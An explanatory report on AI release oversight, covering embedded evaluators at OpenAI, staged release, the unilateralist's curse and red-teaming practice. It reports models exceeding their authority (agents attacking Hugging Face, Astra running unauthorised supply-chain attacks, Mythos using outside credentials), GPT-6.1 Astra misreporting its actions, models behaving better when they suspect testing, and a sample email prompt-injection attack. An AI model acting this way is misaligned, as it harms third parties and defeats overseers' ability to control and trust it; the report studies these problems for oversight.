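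| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved versions of the model and records of its training, evaluation and monitoring | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations good enough? | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records of earlier runs | Results on released models only |

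The published terms give none of the four the power to stop a run. An evaluator who found something alarming would have to persuade OpenAI to act. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or directly to the board's safety committee, which will also receive Transluce's complete findings.

The public may not hear about the most dangerous models. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish the results. The agents that did most of the damage at Hugging Face ran on an internal-only model.

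The engagements are also short. Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI starting in early December, and both sides intend to arrange a broader assessment in 2027. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI is paying Apollo and Goodfire but not METR or Transluce, though those two may accept computing credits.

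Altman's promise of employee-like access remains unfulfilled. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

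The company has some reason to be careful, because evaluators could carry trade secrets to its rivals. But it already screens Transluce's staff and can remove confidential information from reports, so it is less clear why it also needs to choose whom Apollo's evaluators interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent when the company under investigation controls so much of it. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

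A more important gap is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example. Such an analysis might have shown why the on-call staff let the tests continue on 27 June. METR will instead examine a single training run, though it can set its own priorities within that run.

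The terms do improve on those of the summer trial, when METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce may now tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to make Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

### What happens to employees who object?

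Employees often know about a problem before a committee or an outside evaluator does, but they may stay silent if they could lose their jobs for speaking up. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, but gave no details.

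The researchers dispute this. Balesni wrote that he had never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, and that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.

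Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may give an evaluator information that he considers necessary for the investigation and his employer considers secret. Without the findings of OpenAI's inquiry, outsiders cannot judge whether the three broke a clear rule or the company applied it fairly. The researchers warned that their dismissal was already discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was right, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing the rule, without discussing the individuals.

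According to WXPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, the terms of the assessment require the evaluators to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but an employee cannot raise a concern with them in confidence.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Until that May, some of its agreements required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. Altman said OpenAI had removed those clauses so staff would feel comfortable raising concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Kokotajlo, who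 exposed the Bing test, said he had given up his equity to be free to criticise the company, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports.

An anonymous channel would let employees object at less personal risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for one that let staff report suspected violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. Anonymity protects people less when few of them work on the experiment. Only a few researchers used the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so their managers could probably have guessed who had written a report about it.

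## Does releasing a model in stages reduce the harm?

A company that releases a model in stages gives it to a few users first and watches what happens before giving it to more. If the model turns out to be dangerous, it will have harmed fewer people, and the company can still restrict or withdraw it unless it has published the weights. But staging does not protect anyone harmed by a model before its release, as happened to Hugging Face.

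A small first stage is safer than a large one, but it teaches the company less. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users would have less than a 10% chance of revealing a case. A trial with 50,000 users would almost certainly reveal the problem, but the model would harm about five of them. The choice of users matters too, because a company that admits only organisations it trusts may find out how well the model works but will learn little about how criminals would use it.

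### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It had built the model in four sizes, and in February it released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

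OpenAI published the weights of each version, so it could not have taken any of them back. Releasing the model in stages limited how capable the public version was but not how many people could use it. Larger models generally write better, and OpenAI hoped to learn enough from each size to decide whether the next was safe to publish.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, a small number of explicit plans and no direct misuse. The people discussing it seemed to lack the skill to do much, and their interest had declined by mid-May. OpenAI admitted that this method would miss highly skilled groups, such as hackers working for a state, and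 it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

OpenAI also gave four outside research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. The Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people. Its work suggested that each increase in size added less to the difficulty of spotting the text, so the largest model looked less alarming than its size implied.

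Critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI's own monitoring partly supports this, because the company concluded that media attention to its announcement had prompted the talk of misuse. But the staged release also involved nine months of monitoring and outside research, which a publicity stunt would not have needed.

Critics also complained that OpenAI was shutting out researchers, who could not check its claims without the full model. This was partly true. Each partner had to sign a legal agreement or use the larger models through OpenAI's interface, and the negotiations were extensive. Other researchers had only the smaller versions, though from May they could also use a collection of text generated by all four sizes of the model to build detection software.

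Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the precautions worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, at least for the short term. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one, and OpenAI still saw no large-scale misuse.

### How open is a release?

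Irene Solaiman, lead author on the GPT-2 report, later set out a six-level scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

| Level | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, because only the developer uses the model |
| Gradual or staged | Use the model in steps, over a planned period |
| Hosted | Use it through the developer's own website or app |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to a model on the developer's servers |
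| Downloadable | Run and modify their own copy of the weights |
| Fully open | Also examine the data and code behind the model |

Staged release differs from the others because it is a way of moving along the scale and can stop at any point. The step from the fourth level to the fifth matters most for harm to third parties, because the developer can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards on every copy or switch the model off.

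A developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts, but not to copies that people have already downloaded. In 2026 a US government export control directive suspended access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

A company can also lose control of its timetable. In 2022 Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, offered the model on its own servers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes, so 12 days was far too short. A lab that plans to learn between stages therefore has to keep the weights secure.

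### The unilateralist's curse

Even a lab that keeps its weights secure cannot control what other developers publish. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2. He intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown students published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible, so a replica became public despite Leahy's decision.

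Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, explain why this is likely to happen often. When several people can each take an action alone, the one who judges it most favourably decides for everyone. If the action is harmful, that person has probably made the largest mistake. Adding people makes a mistaken decision more likely, even if they all care only about the common good.

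Suppose five labs can each publish the weights of a dangerous model, and that doing so is worth −1 to the world. Each lab's estimate of this value equals the true value plus a random error, and the lab publishes if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

A lab will wrongly publish only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time, so it correctly holds back 84% of the time. The chance that all five labs hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one publishes. With ten labs, that chance rises to 82%.

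The result depends heavily on whether the labs make the same mistakes and whether they talk to one another.

| How the five labs decide | Chance of a harmful release |
|---|---|
| Separately, with independent errors | 58% |
| Separately, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 41% |
| Separately, with identical errors | 16% |
| By majority vote, with independent errors | 3% |
| By averaging their estimates, with independent errors | 1% |
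| By averaging their estimates, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 10% |

Real labs hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and often use the same outside testers, so their errors are probably correlated. This makes it less likely that one lab's judgment will differ from the rest, but it also makes consultation less useful, because labs that share a blind spot will reassure one another. Averaging their judgments reduces the risk from 58% to 1% if the errors are independent, but only from 41% to 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

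Staged release can help by giving a lab better evidence. If limited trials halved the standard deviation of every lab's error, each lab would wrongly publish about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five did so would fall from 58% to 11%. This assumes that all five run the trials. If four were careful and the fifth published on its first impression, the risk would be at least 16% from the fifth lab alone.

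Labs that cannot consult one another can still set themselves a stricter standard. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each lab ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In the example, if each lab published only when its estimate exceeded +1, the risk would again be 11%. A release truly worth +1 would still have a 97% chance of going ahead, because only one of the five labs would need to approve it.

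Bostrom and his co-authors also propose that people defer to a law, custom or group decision even when they privately disagree with it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that they concede history does not clearly support this advice. People who acted without permission have often done a lot of good, and a rule that everybody must agree would have stopped them. This is a strong objection to applying the rule to every new idea. It is weaker for the weights of a dangerous model, because weights that were withheld by mistake can still be released later, but published weights can't be recalled.

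The model also leaves out profit. Labs earn money and attract attention by releasing AI models, so their errors are unlikely to average zero. If all five labs were slightly too optimistic, the chance of a harmful release would be above 58%.

### Who got the strongest models first in 2026?

Anthropic revived staged release on a large scale on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In the announcement that Willison quotes, the company said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic wanted people who maintain important software to find and fix those flaws before attackers could exploit them.

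The first users were 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The terms, described in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements and have code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

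The eight weeks between these steps produced useful evidence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

But finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic also used the model to examine over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company expected many more patches soon, since it normally gives maintainers 90 days, and it probably missed some patches that were made without an announcement. Even so, it concluded that the main obstacle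 to better security was now the work of checking, reporting and repairing flaws.

If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, it would have discovered this bottleneck while attackers were using the same tool. However, the trial could not show how criminals would misuse the model or whether safeguards would stop them, because all the participants were defenders.

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it published the system card for Fable 5, a model with Mythos-level abilities and safeguards to block dangerous uses. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, but Anthropic itself decided when they were good enough.

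By November, Anthropic was offering the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is widely available, while Mythos 5.2 is mainly for vetted security teams and life scientists. Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws, without going through the vetting programme for security teams. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. If so, the company has learned to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately, which it could hardly have done without many ordinary users.

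Mythos itself also improved. Anthropic tested successive versions in more than 1,800 situations where the test environment was deliberately weak. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This suggests that early users had the version most likely to overstep its limits, which is a reason to keep their number small. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

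OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. It released the model first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. A few days may be enough to catch an obvious fault but not to learn much about misuse, so the restriction on dangerous abilities matters more than the short delay before wider release.

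Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted it to a small group working mainly on cyber defence. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes the group as governments and trusted partners in Google's Fairwind programme. Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

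Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google had promised to widen access once it was satisfied that Argon was robust enough. Two weeks later, Google released it to developers and paying subscribers, presenting evidence that was mostly about usefulness. For example, Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* mentions that Google's agents submitted over 35% more code with Argon's help and had to undo less of it. Google may also have learned something about safety in those two weeks, but a customer could not tell from such figures what had made the model safe enough to release.

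### How much time does staging buy?

The head start lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at three months.

Epoch combines many tests into one score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. This standard is generous to open models, because they can count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months.

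The real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public results, and labs do not always release their best work, so a restricted model may be missing from the comparison.

For Mythos Preview, hacking ability matters more than general ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a gap of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher estimate does not show that the gap had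 begun to widen.

A lag of four to seven months from April 2026 would put an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview between August and November. This is only a rough guide, since AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, though not all of them would publish the weights.

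Several months are enough to fix a lot of software. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, though this figure presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. Users then have to install the new version, and until they do, the repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who need months to update their systems may gain little from a head start of the same length.

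Restricting a model may also slow its imitators. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, but this is harder when they cannot get many answers. The average lag behind public models may therefore understate how long a restricted release can delay imitators, though no source quantifies this effect.

Google widened access to Argon after two weeks, which is much shorter than any of these estimates. The threat of an open competitor can therefore explain why a lab would not hold a model back for years, but not why it would widen access so soon. Commercial pressure is a more likely explanation, unless Google had done most of the safety work before the announcement.

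### Should everyone have access?

Supporters of open models object that restricting them also weakens defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says that a gang extorting money from hospitals can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

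Both men have a point, but the Hugging Face example supports delaying release more than Delangue suggests. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and still useful in an emergency, so defenders can benefit from open models without immediately getting the weights of the most dangerous ones. But the example also shows the downside of never releasing those weights, or of leaving everyone outside a small group with much weaker tools.

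A staged release postpones the other benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data on their own computers and adapt the model to their work, and no company can change it or take it away. Some safety research also requires the weights, including work at AISI itself. These benefits are a good reason to publish most models. For a model that can attack critical software, a lab would have to weigh them against a risk it could never reverse.

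Unequal access is harder to defend. Several of Anthropic's first partners were among the richest companies in the world, and some of them, including Amazon and Google, have invested in Anthropic. A small software company that competes with one of them had to wait, even though attackers might target its customers too. Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software protects the most people. It also examined open-source code and promised $4 million to open-source security groups. That is a reasonable way to distribute a scarce tool, but only about 200 organisations had access by June, and Anthropic says hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

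Nationality and money also influenced who got access next. After the export controls, Anthropic restored US organisations' access to Mythos 5, although foreign hospitals and banks have the same kinds of flaws to repair. Google opened Argon to paying customers while free users still had to wait. Paying makes a user easier to identify, but it is weak evidence that they can be trusted.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board, instead of the developer, should choose who gets early access. The board could choose testers whom a company would overlook, and they might find problems that the company's usual partners would not. Testers who depend on the developer for access may also hesitate to publish embarrassing results, and they would have less to fear if someone else decided who could continue testing.

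## Does red-teaming before release change what is released?

Red-teaming can change what a company releases, but only if testers find a fault while there is time to fix it and someone is willing to delay the launch. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update even though some of its own testers had doubts, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in internal safety tests.

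*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy and blue pieces the Prussians. Security specialists still call the attackers the red team and the defenders the blue team.

### How a red-teaming exercise works

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that reads and sends a customer's email. The red team first decides which harms to look for. One danger is that a stranger emails the customer instructions for the assistant, which then obeys them and forwards private emails. If the team only checks whether the assistant writes abusive messages, it could miss this danger.

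The company also has to choose its testers. Security specialists know how attackers think but may not notice that the assistant misunderstands Swahili or handles a distressed customer badly. Companies often invite outsiders too, because employees know the system well but may share its designers' assumptions.

Each tester needs access to the model for a certain period. Some testers should get the product that customers will use, and others should get the model without its safeguards. If the company keeps training the model during the test, the results may no longer apply to the version it releases.

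Testers record what they typed, the model version, its responses and how often the attack worked. Suppose a malicious email succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts. That is a serious fault because an attacker could send the same email to a million people. The company could train the assistant to ignore instructions in such emails, add a filter, or make the assistant ask the customer before it forwards anything.

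The testers next check whether the repair worked. They need to try reworded versions of the original attack as well as repeating it, because the model may have learned to resist only the original wording. If the original email now fails 50 times out of 50 but a reworded one succeeds 4 times out of 50, the fault remains. The testers should also check that the assistant still forwards emails when the customer wants it to.

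Finally, someone decides whether to release the product. Majumdar and colleagues accept that a company need not fix every risk its testers find, but argue that red-teaming is only a performance unless the company tracks, ranks and fixes the faults and verifies the repairs. A company that promised beforehand to tolerate no more than one successful attack in 1,000 attempts will find it harder to persuade itself that 4 in 50 is acceptable.

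### Red teams under pressure

Many red teams start too late to have much influence, according to *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study based on 15 interviews in China. Six interviewees worked at technology companies, two at specialist testing firms and two on government projects, and five were university researchers. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

Of the 15 participants in the formal study, 11 said testing came after developers had built the software, and 4 said it came just before public release, though these groups may overlap. A serious finding that late can require expensive rework and delay the launch, so managers have a reason to hope that testers find nothing important.

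Some managers tried to influence or stop the tests. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another tester worked on an AI system for weather forecasting. His team paused the sensors that supplied the system and generated false reports of disasters. Managers at first thought the invented disasters might make good social media promotion. Later they became furious and ordered the team to stop, although the blue team could not fix the underlying fault.

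Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant said that working closely with the developers made attacks less creative, because testers knew how the model had been trained and looked for faults accordingly.

A company can also narrow the test until it is easy to pass. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot use them. Such a test can show whether a chatbot avoids those terms, but not whether its advice is safe. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would concentrate on the worst.

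Red-teaming can harm the testers. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic material. In one team, managers gradually reassigned the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained that it affected their lives. A team testing a therapy chatbot took more care of the people in its experiment and arranged for a human counsellor to help users who showed signs of distress.

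The interviews show how red-teaming can fail, but not how often. The sample was small, participants helped to recruit one another, and their experience may not resemble that of testers at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the incentive to ignore problems found late exists outside China too, because rework costs money everywhere.

### Does red-teaming mainly reassure the public?

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that red-teaming helps companies make safety claims that the tests cannot support. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests always leaves gaps, and red-teaming can find only some of them. They compare this with testing ordinary software. A program that makes 60 independent yes-or-no choices can run in 2^60 ways, and checking them all at a million tests a second would take over 36,000 years.

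Testers can check only a sample of a system's behavior. To conclude from it that the whole system is reliable, they have to make assumptions about the faults they have not found. A chatbot is even harder to check because its users can type anything. If the company publishes the weights, users can also change the model after the tests. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training.

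In their view, routinely testing systems and announcing the tests calms public unease when companies cannot prove what people want to hear. This supports the commercial development of systems that nobody can guarantee. Majumdar and colleagues also complain that companies test what they have already built. They want red-teaming to start at the planning stage, when the team can still ask whether the product needs AI at all.

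Red-teaming can be useful without guaranteeing anything, because each fault that testers find and fix is one fewer for attackers to use. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing, then ran new automated attacks to check its improvements. This is better practice than that of a manager in the Chinese study, who told testers not to bother with attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed them. Spelda and Stritecky themselves acknowledge some evidence that classifiers make jailbreaking harder.

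The argument that red-teaming gives false reassurance is strong against a company that calls a model safe because it was red-teamed, but it does not show that red-teaming is useless. A company can avoid giving that reassurance by publishing what its testers looked for, what they found and what it left unfixed. System cards are supposed to contain this information, though some are published late or not at all.

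Even honest results depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, citing among other evidence a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. AISI also tested Astra before its public release and found the opposite in simulated hacking exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it attacked even after an explicit warning that any unlisted target was out of bounds.

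Both findings could be correct, since a model may behave well in ordinary coding but badly when its task is to hack. AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and said that Astra's behaviour might have been different because it detected that the exercise was simulated. Customers of the public version may therefore see much less of this behaviour. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have thought Astra was simply the safer model.

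Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good result weaker evidence of safety. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

### Three decisions at OpenAI

An April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

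The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it. But some of the experts who had spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

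OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the experts' unease. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judged the model by ratings similar to the thumbs-up ratings it had used to help train it. If people tend to approve of flattery, both sets of ratings favor a more flattering model. The experts were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

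OpenAI called launching the update "the wrong call", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also concludes that the company released it prematurely. The update had not gone through a full red-teaming exercise, which OpenAI reserved for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle, but later concluded that no launch is small.

It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to act on testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good.

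Pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to change its plans in August 2026. The company slowed the release and expanded its safety testing because of the possible "Critical" rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also had to strengthen the model's protections against misuse for hacking.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and describes the cancellation as a rare case of a major developer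 shelving a model for safety reasons.

GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave a false account of its actions, and it went beyond its assigned task without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying there was a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. It had also become more willing to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Customers want a persistent agent, but persistence was also one cause of the attack on Hugging Face.

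| Release | What testing suggested | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Good scores and user ratings, but some experts were uneasy | Released it and withdrew it within days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Slowed the release and restricted dangerous abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations | Cancelled the release |

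OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, but its circumstances had also changed. By September 2026 the company was dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack, and another agent exceeding its authority would have been very embarrassing. It was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so customers would still have a product to use if it cancelled an update.

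In both of the 2026 cases, the warning came from formal evaluations, whereas the warning OpenAI overruled in 2025 was only an impression. The harder part of OpenAI's promise is to stop a launch when testers are uneasy but the scores are good, and neither of the 2026 decisions required that.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes improvements in the model's slides, documents and spreadsheets. To check whether OpenAI had also fixed GPT-6.1's faults, an outsider would want to compare the two models' scores on the evaluations in which GPT-6.1 did badly, but the reports of the cancellation did not name those evaluations.

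### How long do testers get?

Testers need enough time to find a fault, wait for the repair and test again. If a team has one week and discovers a serious problem on the fifth day, it has two days left for the repair and further testing. The company must then either postpone the launch or release the model with a repair that nobody has properly checked.

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed safety testing of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week, and that some safety staff felt pressure to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's forthcoming models, while GPT-4's testers had had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were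 discovered only after two months.

OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is partly convincing, since a program can try thousands of known attacks overnight. It is less convincing for faults nobody has thought of yet, which people tend to discover by using a model for a long time.

The available dates give only a rough idea of how long testers had with the models of 2026. OpenAI announced its expanded testing of GPT-6 Astra on 7 August and began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days later. That is longer than the periods reported in 2025, but it includes the company's own testing and does not show how long AISI or any other outside tester had the model. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI will have several weeks or months, though their job is not to approve a particular release.

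### Testing without the company's permission

Once a model is public, researchers outside the company can look for faults that the company's own testers missed, but the terms of service often forbid this. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice in order to report the fault may be breaking the same rule as a criminal who wants to use the advice.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed protections for researchers who evaluate and red-team AI systems. They examined the policies of seven AI companies and knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Researchers who are suspended without a refund can spend hundreds of dollars replacing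 their accounts.

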